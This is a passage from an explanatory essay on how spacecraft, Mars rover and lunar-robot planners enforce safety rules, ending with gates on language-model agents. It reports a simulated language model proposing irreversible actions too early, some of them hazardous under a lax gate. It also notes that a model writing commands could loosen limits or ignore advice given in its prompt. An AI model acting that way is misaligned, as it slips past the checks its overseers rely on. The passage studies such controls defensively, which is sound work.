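SCL also had a version of the deletion rule, which required a successful downlink before SCL could clear the recorder. Because the downlink had not happened, SCL rejected the command to clear the images. Operators noticed the warnings, started the downlink by hand and received the data. If SCL had cleared the recorder at the scheduled time, it could have erased images that nobody had received. The rule worked because it required evidence of success. A rule that blocked deletion only after a reported transmission failure might have allowed it, since the transmission had never begun. Tran and colleagues don't say whether a "successful" downlink required confirmation from the ground station, so the rule may still have let SCL delete images that were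 lost in transmission.

The team deleted the faulty condition. Switching the transmitter on and checking the readings before sending any data might have been a narrower repair that kept some of the rule's apparent purpose. Tran and colleagues don't discuss this option.

On 31 January 2005, CASPER deleted a planned ground contact because its model allowed the transmitter to change only from off to on or from on to off. Several hours earlier, operators had made an unscheduled contact and switched the transmitter on themselves. The next planned contact began by switching the transmitter on, which conflicted with CASPER's record that it was already on. The operators switched the transmitter off when they finished, so the conflict would have disappeared without any repair. But CASPER did not restore the contact, because adding an activity so close to its start time was risky.

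The engineers deleted this constraint too, after deciding that removing it posed no risk to the satellite. The rule described how the transmitter normally changed state, and breaking it in this way caused no harm. Tran and colleagues suggest that the planner could also put off resolving a conflict until it has to, which would have given the operators time to switch the transmitter off. That feature was still experimental, and they did not use it on EO-1.

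In two other cases the rules were reasonable but the information was wrong. On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's clock code led SCL to record a successful image-preparation step as failed. SCL then blocked the first analysis program that depended on this step, and CASPER removed a later one from the schedule. On 26 February 2005, a heavily loaded processor delayed the report that a camera cover had closed, so SCL sent the command to close it again. The extra command did no harm, but repeating a command is not always safe, since an agent that repeats a payment because the receipt came late pays twice. For both cases, Tran and colleagues propose checking more than one reading before concluding that a step has failed.

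None of these four anomalies endangered the satellite. Two came from over-restriction, and in a third a false record blocked useful work. This suggests that hand-written rules can often fail by blocking too much, even after several reviews. It does not show that missing rules were rare, because Tran and colleagues described only some of the anomalies, and a missing rule goes unnoticed until the hazard arises, whereas somebody notices the lost image or contact when a rule blocks a wanted action. In later accounts, the same group wrote that the 2004 software "operated flawlessly" over several years. Given the missed contact in 2005, this is best read as a claim about the satellite's safety and overall output.

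The repairs were quick because operators noticed the problem, could find its cause in the logs and understood the hardware well enough to judge whether a rule was needed. Deleting a rule was also less risky on EO-1 than it would have been in a system with one layer, because the fault protection remained in place.

### Heat and pointing

Many of EO-1's constraints were easy to encode. For example, the recorder could hold at most 63 files, so the planner only had to add up the files each activity would create. Heat and pointing were much harder. Chien, Tran and colleagues explain in *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints* (2009) how the team handled both in a major software upgrade. They changed the paper's temperature limits and some other constants to comply with export controls, so those numbers do not describe the real instrument, but they left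 the image counts unchanged.

Hyperion contained two modules that heated and cooled at different rates but shared one power control. A warm-up long enough for one module might contribute to overheating the other. The engineers tried three models of Hyperion's temperature in turn.

In the first model, the temperature jumped when the instrument came on and returned to normal after a cooling period. This needed little computing, because each use changed the predicted temperature only twice. It was very inaccurate when a second image came before the instrument had cooled. The next model made the cooling period longer if the instrument had started warm, but it still gave poor estimates for a long run of images. The final model moved through the schedule in small time steps. In simplified form, with T as the temperature of one module:

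Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + h if the instrument is on, and Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ − c if it is off,

where h and c are the heating and cooling per step, and cooling stops when the module reaches its resting temperature. The planner could now test the actual requirement, that T never exceeds its limit. The cost was more computing, because adding one image could change every later temperature. The model was still only approximate, since the real instrument heats more slowly and cools faster when it is hot. But the planner only needed to know whether a set of images would overheat the instrument and how long a warm-up each image required.

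Records of past operations were not enough to test this model. They covered thousands of images, but operators had never taken more than two before switching the instrument off, and the upgrade would allow up to four. The team therefore ran an in-flight experiment, switching the instrument on and off as if it were taking three series of four images.

Pointing was too complicated for the planner to represent. EO-1 turned by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which had speed limits and affected image sharpness. A separate program on the ground worked out whether the satellite could turn from one target to the next, and the planner could use its answers but not the calculations behind them. *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) reports that the program took about 20 seconds to answer a typical request on a fast workstation.

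Some of the program's answers were also inconsistent. It might reject target B followed by C, yet accept A followed by B and then C. The second answer shows that the satellite could get from B to C, so the program had failed to find that manoeuvre when A was absent. Before scheduling began, the team therefore built the combinations of images that the satellite could take in one series. The planner then chose among these combinations and checked the constraints it could represent, such as heat and storage.

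Sherwood and colleagues describe a simpler method the team had used earlier for changes made in orbit. After every image, the satellite returned to pointing straight down and brought its wheels to rest. Every manoeuvre began from the same state, so the values calculated on the ground stayed valid whatever order the manoeuvres ran in. This wasted time on unnecessary turns, but it let the onboard planner rearrange images without calculating new manoeuvres.

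The upgrade reduced these restrictions. In a test on four weekly schedules from spring 2009, the average rose from 130 images a week with the old software to 217 with the new, a gain of 67%. A simplified scheduler that ignored heat and manoeuvres could fit in at most 243. In real operations, where engineering work also took up time, the weekly total rose from 91–115 in January 2009 to 146–187 that September.

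Better thermal and pointing rules probably explain only part of the increase in images. The new software also scheduled 51 high-speed downlinks a week instead of 32, which freed storage, and it dropped an artificial rule that two images taken together must have the same priority. Most of the extra images had low priority, and a score that weighted images by importance rose by less than 1%. The old restrictions had therefore prevented many images but few of the most important ones, partly because the operations team already avoided requesting important images that it expected to conflict.

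### Why the planner reused the same sequences

CASPER's engineers gave it templates instead of having it search for new ways to achieve a goal. A template breaks a high-level activity, such as taking an image, into a fixed set of smaller steps, including preparing the instruments and the work needed afterwards. The planner mainly decided which activities to include and when to run them. Chien and colleagues explained in a 2009 paper that "novelty in sequencing is discouraged" because safety matters so much in space operations. Repeating the same sequences makes them easier to test. The researchers also said that operators rarely find a new way of doing something and much more often need to fit many familiar sequences into one schedule.

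Templates also help to enforce rules, as when pairing the on and off commands helps prevent overheating. But somebody has to write each template in advance. To have the software pursue a new kind of goal, the EO-1 team had to identify the necessary activities, find their constraints and put the enlarged model through review. The team started with instrument calibrations and added science images, downlinks and pointing as it gained experience. A general-purpose language-model agent can attempt a new task without this preparation, so its developers don't get the same opportunity to review the sequence of actions before the agent carries it out.

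## Perseverance's onboard planner, in use since 2023

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. Since October 2023, an onboard planner has decided when the rover's activities run. JPL uses the name Simple Planner for both this planner and its supporting ground tools. The onboard planner works only with activities that people send it, whereas EO-1's software could add its own observations to the schedule.

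Operators previously sent the rover a master sequence that started every activity, heater and nap at a fixed time. They couldn't predict exactly how long an activity would take, so they planned for long durations. On Curiosity, an older Mars rover that works the same way, activities took on average 28% less time than planned, as Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* (2024). Under this system, a rover that finishes early stays awake until the next start time. This wastes energy, because an awake rover uses more power than its source supplies, so its battery charges only during sleep.

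### Timing and content

For each activity, operators send a record with its priority, expected duration, power use, permitted start times and command sequence. The record also lists the equipment the activity needs, the parts that must be warm, and any activities that must come first. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains that the planner only starts the command sequences, as the master sequence did before. The planner chooses when to start each one, when to run the heaters and when the rover sleeps, and it leaves out activities that don't fit. It cannot write a sequence or move a communication window.

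The team assured the rover's scientists that "YOU control the content (as always)" (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). People still control it, although NASA (2026) reports two demonstrations in which generative AI planned routes, the second on 10 December 2025.

This division of work reduces what the planner's constraints have to cover. Engineers can review each sequence as before, then check only whether it would still be safe at another time or alongside another activity. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that shortly before landing, the team had automated checks for only about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules. Because people wrote the sequences, they could keep checking many of the other rules by hand.

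Timing and content are not completely separate, though. Some sequences contained logic that relied on exact times, and their teams had to change it. Waldram also describes a heater whose switching puts extra mechanical load on the sample-handling arm. To avoid this, operators had to keep the rover awake across several activities when the planner would normally have let it sleep. A sequence can also start another autonomous program, such as the navigation software that steers the rover around hazards. The planner decides when such a drive starts but not the route. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026) that the rover has covered about three-quarters of its distance this way.

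If a record omits that a sequence uses the arm, the planner could schedule two arm activities at once, and other software would have to catch the conflict. Gaines describes the planner as sitting on top of the protections that already guarded the rover against human command errors, including checks on competing uses of equipment and monitors for power, battery charge and temperature. The planner's requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same program as requests from the ground, and that program checks that sleep won't interrupt a communication window.

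### How the planner builds a schedule

Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, and Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, describe the algorithm. In each run, the planner goes through the activities as follows:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority among those not yet considered.
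2. For each of its constraints, find the intervals of time that would satisfy it, then keep only the times that satisfy all of them. If none remain, leave the activity out.
3. Within the remaining times, look for a start that allows the necessary heating and waking, keeps the battery above its minimum charge and keeps total power below its maximum.
4. If there is such a start, place the activity there and do not move it again during this run. Otherwise leave it out. Then go on to the next activity.

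In an example with invented times, a half-hour imaging activity may start between 10:00 and 13:00. Another activity is using the camera mast from 11:00 to 12:00, so the imaging must start by 10:30 or wait until 12:00. The imaging must also follow a drive that ends at 10:45, which leaves only start times from 12:00 to 13:00. The planner then checks whether the rover can be awake and the camera warm at one of those times without draining the battery too far.

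Heating is the most complicated part because motors and instruments take longer to heat when the air is colder, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. The planner simplifies this by dividing the day into intervals, 10 minutes long in Parjan and Gaines's account, and treating the temperature as constant within each.

Because the planner never backtracks, it can miss a workable schedule. For example, activities A and B might both need the arm, but A can run at 10:00 or 12:00 and B only at 10:00. If A has the higher priority, the planner may place it at 10:00 and drop B, although moving A to 12:00 would make room for both. Remote Agent's planner could have undone its first choice, but its searches were far slower. Perseverance's planner takes six seconds on average, on a slow processor that it shares with about 90 software tasks.

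The simpler search also let the team prove that the planner always finishes. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that every part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work for a given input. The team had replaced a root-finding routine in the heating calculation with a table, partly to secure this guarantee. When the planner misses a possible schedule, the mission loses some science, but enforcement isn't weakened, since every activity the planner places has passed all the checks.

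Agrawal and colleagues describe Crosscheck, a ground tool that runs the same algorithm as the onboard planner to show operators why an activity did not fit. It first uses a binary search through the priority order to find the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. Next, it tests the constraints singly, in pairs, in threes and so on, until it finds a combination that leaves no valid time. The user can loosen one of those constraints before sending the plan. On EO-1, engineers found two over-restrictive rules only after those rules had disrupted operations in flight.

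While the rover carries out a schedule, a separate program checks it about once a second. This program can start an activity early if everything it needs is ready, or delay it if not. Larger changes, such as an activity that fails or ends much too early, trigger a new run of the planner. Reich and Chien report an average of about 16 runs per sol, or Martian day, ranging from 5 to 55.

### Dependencies and the deletion rule

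Operators can make an activity depend on the outcome of another. The planner's first release let them require that the other activity had succeeded, that it had finished (successfully or not), or that it had either finished or not been scheduled. The last option prevents one lost activity from cancelling everything after it. Parjan and Gaines tested these conditions with a chain of activities A, B, C and D, each depending on the one before. In one test, B ran so long that C no longer fitted. The planner dropped D as well when the condition was "finished", but still ran D when it was "finished or not scheduled".

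The same choice could break the deletion rule. Suppose a deletion depends on a copying activity. If the condition is "finished", the rover could delete the data even if the copy failed. With "finished or not scheduled", it could also delete data it had never tried to copy. Only "succeeded" matches the rule, provided success means a confirmed copy. The planner would correctly enforce any of the three conditions, so it would not protect an operator who picked the wrong one.

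The planner guards against one kind of mistake, a mistyped reference to an activity. If a condition refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, the planner treats the condition as false, even when the condition is that the activity has *not* been scheduled, which is literally true. This is a form of default deny, the convention of blocking an action unless some rule permits it. A mistyped reference may therefore prevent an activity, but it won't allow one by accident.

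### Cutting the tests down to size

JPL began developing Simple Planner in 2016 and started its test campaign in October 2021. EO-1's engineers had mainly tested variations on whole scenarios. Reich and Chien judged that approach insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex, conditions on Mars vary more than in orbit, and a rover's activities are less predictable. Each run of the planner can also change the course of the day, so 16 runs with just two possible results each would allow 65,536 possible days.

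The team therefore tested one capability at a time, such as handing over from one plan to the next, managing energy, heating, sleeping, or responding to a fault. Engineers set up conditions to trigger a particular behaviour, for example by feeding in a false temperature, and linked each test to the requirements it covered. The campaign had 182 test cases in 35 groups. Reich and Chien list 139 requirements and guidance items that passed, while Parjan and Gaines give 154 requirements for the first release alone, so they probably counted differently.

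Testing capabilities separately can miss problems that arise only when several interact, so the team converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out under the old system and ran them with the planner in control. The team dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have simulated many days with randomly chosen conditions, because it had plans and measurements from about 500 sols on Mars. Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

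Real records contain realistic combinations of temperature, battery charge and duration, which random sampling can get wrong. But like EO-1's records, they include only conditions that had already occurred, in this case under schedules people fixed in advance.

The campaign produced 59 problem reports. Engineers corrected some of the faults in the software and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule for operators. As on Deep Space 1, people therefore still had to apply some of the rules that prevented problems with the planner.

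The team also scaled back its checks of each day's plan. It had first intended to simulate the many ways a day might unfold, but settled on simulating the most likely one and responding to problems that actually arise. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the possible days have few important differences because there are limits on the order of activities, which ones can run in parallel, and what time of day they can run. This approach is reasonable for a rover with several layers of protection, but it means that operators approve a plan without seeing every schedule it could produce.

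### Releasing authority in steps

The mission had hoped to use the planner within 90 days of landing, but it took more than two and a half years. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that the project was paused from April 2020 to May 2022, although testing of the flight software began during the pause. The delay gave operators time to get used to parts of the system. From landing onwards, a version of the planner on the ground added heating and sleep to plans people had made. In August 2023, shortly before the onboard planner took over, operators began routinely giving activities constraints instead of only fixed times.

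Waldram describes the stages by which the onboard planner gained control:

| Date | Stage | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | Short trial | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that moved no mechanisms |
| May to July 2023 | Extended trial | More dummy activities, with heating, sleep and communication windows |
| May to July 2023 | Full-day trial | A whole sol of real science and engineering activities |
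| From 5 October 2023 | First operational phase | Start times and naps, with activities kept in order |
| Complete by May 2024 | Second operational phase | Reordering within limits, optional activities and longer drives |

Between the trials and the first operational use, the team rehearsed for two weeks with a nearly identical rover on Earth. More than 150 staff were trained. The team also listed the conditions under which it would return to the old system, including persistently long planning shifts, gaps in command checking and any strange heating behaviour.

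JPL compares the first operational phase to an accordion, because activities could shrink, stretch or shift but stayed in order. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that ground software added constraints to every plan to keep activities in sequence, reduce parallel work and limit how far a start time could move. Once the operators trusted the planner and engineers had tested the later capabilities, the team could lift these constraints to give the planner more freedom. Connell and colleagues write that winning agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software.

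In the second phase, operators could mark activities as optional, and the planner would run them only if enough time and energy remained. Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that 96% of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 sols. These activities added about 7.7% to the activities operators had directly requested. Drives could also start earlier and last longer when conditions were better than expected.

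Several capabilities built into the flight software were never used. One would have let the planner choose between versions of an activity that used different amounts of time or energy, and another would have let it extend an activity until time or energy ran out. The others included pausing for radio passes, aiming for preferred start times, optimising data volume and handling complicated logical dependencies. Waldram says their benefit did not justify the effort of testing them and preparing operators to use them. For longer drives, the team found it simpler to plan a generous duration and have the drive's own sequence stop the drive if the battery ran low. Moffi and colleagues say the mission cut its three planned phases to two because the simpler system already met its objectives.

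JPL later took a similar approach to the rover's driving software. An August 2025 update included new driving features that Maimone's team kept disabled until it could finish testing them.

### The operating record

By 29 January 2025, the planner had executed 257 plans covering 429 sols, with 6,917 scheduling runs and 7,810 activities operators had requested. The mission had filed 159 incident reports since October 2023, 25 of which concerned Simple Planner. Waldram says the team counted anything new in operations, so this category was broad. None of the incidents required a return to the old system, though the rover did use it during software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts communication between Earth and Mars.

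People caught far more of the 25 problems on the ground than in flight. Six reports concerned failed activities, and Waldram attributes more of these to flaws in the heating information prepared on the ground than to the flight software. Gaines describes two incidents in which the software contributed to lost work. In one, an activity went unscheduled, and in the other, the rover rejected a plan file after an unusual activation. As on EO-1, the known failures mostly led to lost work and did not endanger the craft.

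Moffi and colleagues credit the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving by late 2024. After two failed attempts to collect samples in October 2023, the planner switched the rover off early and saved about 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again the next sol instead of recharging. These figures come from the people who built and operated the system, who also report its weaknesses. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the mission still used three power models that disagreed, and that workarounds in the heating software could make the rover's behaviour look physically impossible to operators.

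JPL's most recent published totals appear to be those of 25 September 2025. By then, the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling runs, still without an incident that forced the team back to the old system. If every plan carried the same independent risk of such an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on that risk would be about 0.8% per plan.

This is good evidence for giving a planner more authority in stages, but each stage concerned only which activities ran and when. Operators had requested 11,864 activities by then, and people had prepared the sequence behind each one. The planner could arrange those activities in ways nobody had reviewed, but it could not introduce a new kind of action.

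## Language models as planners for rovers

Perseverance's onboard planner chooses when a drive starts, but not its route. For two drives in December 2025, engineers at JPL had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, draft the routes. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Unlike Remote Agent's planner, Claude has no domain model that engineers could review in advance. JPL instead checked both plans on the ground before sending them to Mars, as missions did before they had planners on board.

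### From orbital images to drive commands

Rover drivers normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude did this planning instead. Claude received high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the terrain. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

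Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers ran the model in Claude Code, a coding agent, and gave it data and know-how from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format based on XML (text with labelled tags) that dates from the Mars Exploration Rovers. Software can check a plan in a formal language by reading each command and simulating its effect, which it could not do reliably with a route described in English.

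### Checks on the ground and limits on the rover

JPL checked the plan by running the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to Anthropic, the team uses this simulation every day, and it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. The number of variables indicates how detailed the simulation was, not how many flight rules or hazards it covered. The simulation can predict only hazards that are present in the simulated terrain.

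Engineers also reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. The drivers split the route more precisely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not received showed the ripples more clearly. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that drivers also planned the start of the second drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. These details suggest that Claude drafted most of the route and people finished it, although JPL's announcement describes a route made without input from human route planners.

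While following the draft, the rover used its self-driving software to plot its own path from one waypoint to the next. The software may choose a route only within the "keep-in zones" marked on NASA's map. In the standard driving mode that Maimone and colleagues describe, it avoids zones that human planners have ruled out and obstacles that it detects with stereo cameras. Other settings limit how steep a slope the rover may climb and stop a drive if the wheels slip too much.

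This protection was partly independent of Claude because it used different information. If Claude missed a boulder in the orbital images, the rover's cameras could still detect it from the ground. Loose sand is harder to detect, and the rover's own checks may detect it too late because they can measure slip only once the rover is already slipping. Maimone and colleagues describe a hill that looked like ground the rovers had crossed easily before but gave the wheels very little grip. An earlier Mars rover, Spirit, drove into sand in 2009 and never got out. The one edit that Anthropic describes also concerned sand.

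Commands can also change the limits. On a drive in December 2024, drivers switched off the standard response to failures of visual odometry, which measures the rover's movement from camera images, because featureless ground kept triggering it. Instead they required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They had good reasons, including a design specification that the rover could still free itself after that much wheel motion without progress. But a model that writes command files might also write a command that loosens a limit. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports whether software restricted the commands Claude could use. NASA's caption also leaves out who drew the keep-in zones. If Claude drew them, any mistake it made in reading the terrain would affect the zones too.

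Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to establish reliability. The calculation that put an upper bound of 0.8% on the failure rate for the onboard planner's 384 plans gives a bound of about 78% for two drives. The successes also resulted from the whole process, including the edits to Claude's routes. Neither account compares Claude's unedited routes with routes that drivers drew over the same ground. The drives therefore show that a language model can draft a usable route for people and software to check, but not that its routes would be safe without those checks.

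The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. If people still review every plan, most of that saving would have to come from drafting. After a small team spent three weeks trying generative AI on several operations tasks, JPL (2025) presented the system as help for rover planners. JPL does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) described the rover as driving between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

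### Reversible and irreversible actions at a lunar base

Checking every plan on the ground requires time and a link to Earth. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, studied a language model that has little of either. In their experiments, which were all simulated, a rover maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole, where Earth can stay below the horizon for 13 days. The language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes actions from a fixed list of skills, such as driving to a place, pressing a button or picking up a part. A program called Thoth acts as a gate that controls whether each action goes ahead.

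In one mission, a power unit has tripped, and a reset fails because a module inside is broken. The inventory lists a spare, but it doesn't work either. The remaining good modules are in units that are switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so a flight rule requires approval from Earth first. Approval takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon set.

Thoth marks each fact about the base as true, false or undecided. It marks a fact true or false only on the basis of trusted survey data or physical measurements, not the inventory or, as in *NOMOS*, the model's assertions. If a measurement after an action is inconclusive, Thoth marks the fact undecided, even if it was previously marked true or false.

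Every action has preconditions, facts that must hold for it to be safe and to work. Huang and colleagues also divide actions by whether the rover can undo them. An action that takes the base from state s to state s′ is irreversible if no series of reversible actions leads from s′ back to s. This depends on what the rover can do. It can't replace a damaged connector, for example, although astronauts could. Only two actions in the study are irreversible: removing a module from a unit that is switched on, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks in place. Removing the module from a unit that is switched off is reversible, so Thoth checks the unit's power state before it classifies the action.

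The study compares three rules for when an action may go ahead. Two of them, K-replanner and FF-Replan, are named after earlier planning methods. The third, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), is new.

| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Every precondition known to be true | Every precondition known to be true |
| FF-Replan | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false |
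| AKR | No precondition known to be false, and only one attempt on each unverified guess | Every precondition known to be true |

The planners would apply the deletion rule differently when it is unknown whether a backup exists. FF-Replan would let the agent delete the file, because nothing shows that the backup is missing. K-replanner and AKR would both query the backup system first. K-replanner would also require proof before harmless steps, so the agent would have to check that a folder exists before trying to open it. AKR would let the agent try, since a failed attempt wastes only a little time. AKR applies a form of default deny only to irreversible actions. Under AKR, an office agent that can restore files from a recycle bin could move them there freely, and would need to confirm that a backup exists only before emptying the bin.

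When AKR blocks an irreversible action, Thoth finds the quickest set of measurements that would establish the missing facts before any deadline. Reading the label on a part takes 5.7 seconds, while a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If no set of measurements can establish the facts in time, Thoth stops the mission and reports the action it could not allow.

### What the gate guaranteed

The safety argument for AKR is short:

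- **Sound knowledge:** every fact that Thoth marks as true is true.
- **Enforcement:** Thoth starts an irreversible action only if it marks every precondition as true.
- **Therefore:** every precondition of an irreversible action is true when the action starts.

As in the argument for a correct plan, the conclusion holds no matter how badly the language model plans. The first premise requires that measurements are accurate and that actions have only the effects listed in their descriptions.

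Huang and colleagues tested the argument in 254,000 simplified trials and 165 runs of a detailed physics simulation. Only the physics runs used the language model. The simplified trials used a conventional search program instead, so that the researchers could inject faults at chosen rates. In 21,000 trials with accurate measurements, AKR allowed no hazardous actions (irreversible actions with a false precondition), even when every entry in the inventory was wrong. Since the argument predicts this result, these trials mainly confirm that the program implements the rule correctly.

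The trials with faulty measurements are more informative. AKR still allowed no hazardous actions when up to 2% of readings were wrong. It allowed a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5% were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10% were wrong. In the physics runs, 0.72% of readings were wrong. But the errors in the trials were independent, whereas a shadow or a dirty lens could spoil several readings at once.

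FF-Replan allowed hazardous actions in about 7% of the trials with accurate measurements. Most of the false preconditions involved unchecked facts, and none came from the faults that the researchers had injected into the planner. The search program could assume that an unchecked fact was favourable, so it rarely planned a measurement before an irreversible action. This suggests that even a modelled planner needs a strict gate if its model lets it act on assumptions.

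In the physics runs, the language model often proposed irreversible actions too early. Across 58 runs under AKR, it did so 19 times on its own, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. Thoth withheld all 23. Under FF-Replan, with the same model and prompt, all 21 such proposals went ahead, and eight were hazardous. Six of those eight occurred in the nine runs where the researchers had inserted a proposal, so the model's own rate of hazardous actions was lower than the total implies. In most of the hazardous cases, the rover delivered cargo onto a stand that already held something, and the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

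K-replanner's strictness about everything did not make the rover any safer than AKR did. Both planners prevented every hazardous action in the trials with accurate measurements, but K-replanner's median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times for AKR. K-replanner also got stuck in 328 of 21,000 simplified trials, usually because of a circular condition like the one in EO-1's transmitter rule. The rover had to empty its gripper before it could read a label, but it could only put an object down in a spot it knew was free, and it had to read a label to know that.

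The guarantee covers only the preconditions that people listed. For a delivery, these are the right cargo and a free destination, so AKR would allow a delivery to a cracked stand if the stand was free. The division between reversible and irreversible actions can also be wrong. Thoth treats picking up and putting down parts as reversible, which assumes that the rover doesn't drop them. The rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts, and in five runs under AKR an item ended up where no skill could retrieve it. None of these drops counted as a hazardous action, because the definition includes only actions classed as irreversible. An office agent's developers could make the same mistake by classing "edit file" as reversible when the program sometimes saves a corrupted version.

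### The language model against written procedures

Huang and colleagues also compared the language model with two systems meant to represent the autonomy that space missions already use. In the first, PLEXIL, a language for executing plans, ran procedures written by people. In the second, a planner called EUROPA built plans from a domain model written by people, and PLEXIL carried them out. Both systems retried a failed step up to three times, then stopped and requested a new procedure from Earth.

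The sixteen missions included seven routine resets and deliveries and six contingencies, such as a clogged filter or an occupied delivery stand. One more mission had a second fault after the first repair, and in two the inventory recorded parts in the wrong places. The language model attempted each mission three times and the other systems once. The researchers then revised the procedures and the domain model for the contingencies and ran those missions again:

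| Missions | Language model under AKR | PLEXIL | EUROPA with PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (7) | 19 of 21 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Contingency (6) | 17 of 18 | 0 of 6; 4 of 6 after revision | 0 of 6; 6 of 6 after revision |
| Sequential fault (1) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong record (2) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The researchers chose contingencies that the original procedures did not cover, so the zeros are not very surprising. After the faults had been diagnosed, revising the procedures took 39 minutes of engineering time for PLEXIL and 224 for EUROPA, which then completed every contingency mission. A modelled planner could therefore match the language model once people supplied the missing knowledge. On a real mission, engineers would also need to diagnose the fault from a distance, test the revision and send it to the rover.

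The language model could work without that revision. In the mission with two faults, the rover replaced a failed battery module, and the unit then overheated because a shutter was closed. Thoth's list of facts did not connect closed shutters with overheating. The language model received text descriptions of faults but no list of remedies. It had the rover open the shutter, wait three minutes for the unit to cool, and reset the unit, and the repair held. In other runs, when the arm missed a reset button, the PLEXIL procedure repeated the same press, while the language model moved the rover or stowed the arm before trying again.

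For routine work, the written procedures were better. They completed a typical delivery in under eight minutes, while the language model took 20 minutes and about three times as many steps. The simulation stopped the mission clock while the model was working, and under AKR these pauses totaled a median of more than 12 minutes per run. A single call took about 16 seconds, which matters when a unit can overheat within 30 seconds of a reset.

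In the study, a language model replaced the modelled planner's search for a plan and its knowledge of how to fix things, but people still wrote the list of skills, their preconditions and more than 350 facts for Thoth to track. The results support using a learned generator where people can describe the dangerous actions in advance, even if they can't foresee every fault. They are weaker evidence about how often a language model would complete such missions, because the researchers tested only one model in one simulated base.

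### Rules as advice in a prompt

Developers can also write a rule into the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated spacecraft in the game Kerbal Space Program. The spacecraft tries to approach a target while a guard tries to intercept the spacecraft. A small language model chooses the direction and duration of each engine burn. Between rounds, a larger model uses recordings of earlier attempts to revise a "playbook" of plain-English rules.

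Many of these rules have a symbolic condition, such as the distance to the guard falling below a threshold. When the condition is true, software adds the rule's text to the prompt. The software gates only what the model reads, so nothing stops the burn if the model continues its pursuit after being told to break it off.

The model chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and adding the playbook P changes this to π(a | s, P). A good rule in the playbook makes a bad action less likely. A gate blocks any bad action it detects, which reduces the chance of executing that action to zero without changing the model's probabilities.

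Advice can still greatly improve performance. In a scenario where the guard blocked the way, the best playbook reduced the average closest approach to the target from 292 metres to 89 and increased the closest distance to the guard from 8 metres to 31. Across four scenarios, the combined score improved by 82% to 99%, although one of the improvements was not statistically significant. In two scenarios that mainly rewarded direct pursuit, a simple fixed steering rule scored better than the language model with its best playbook.

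The gains were also fragile. In the blocking scenario, the average closest distance to the guard fell back to 13 metres with the next version of the playbook. Such a setback is acceptable in a search for better tactics, because Carrasco and colleagues could keep the version that scored best, but not for a flight rule that has to hold on every attempt. *GUIDE* shows that changing the text in a prompt can improve a language model's piloting, but the experiment did not test whether any rule always held.

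Advice and enforcement can also work together. In one of the lunar deliveries, the language model picked up the cargo before checking its label. Thoth blocked the handover until the label was read, so the rover had to put the cargo down, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. A line in the prompt telling the model to read labels first could have avoided most of that delay. If the model had ignored the line, Huang and colleagues' gate would still have blocked the delivery until the rover read the label.

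## Policy code that checks an agent's tool calls

Thoth, the gate in the lunar study, relied on a detailed, human-written description of the base. A company that deploys an office agent rarely has such a description of its business, but it does have a list of the tools the agent can call. The company's developers can write conditions on each call in a formal language and have a program evaluate them. This approach is called policy-as-code.

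### One request at a time

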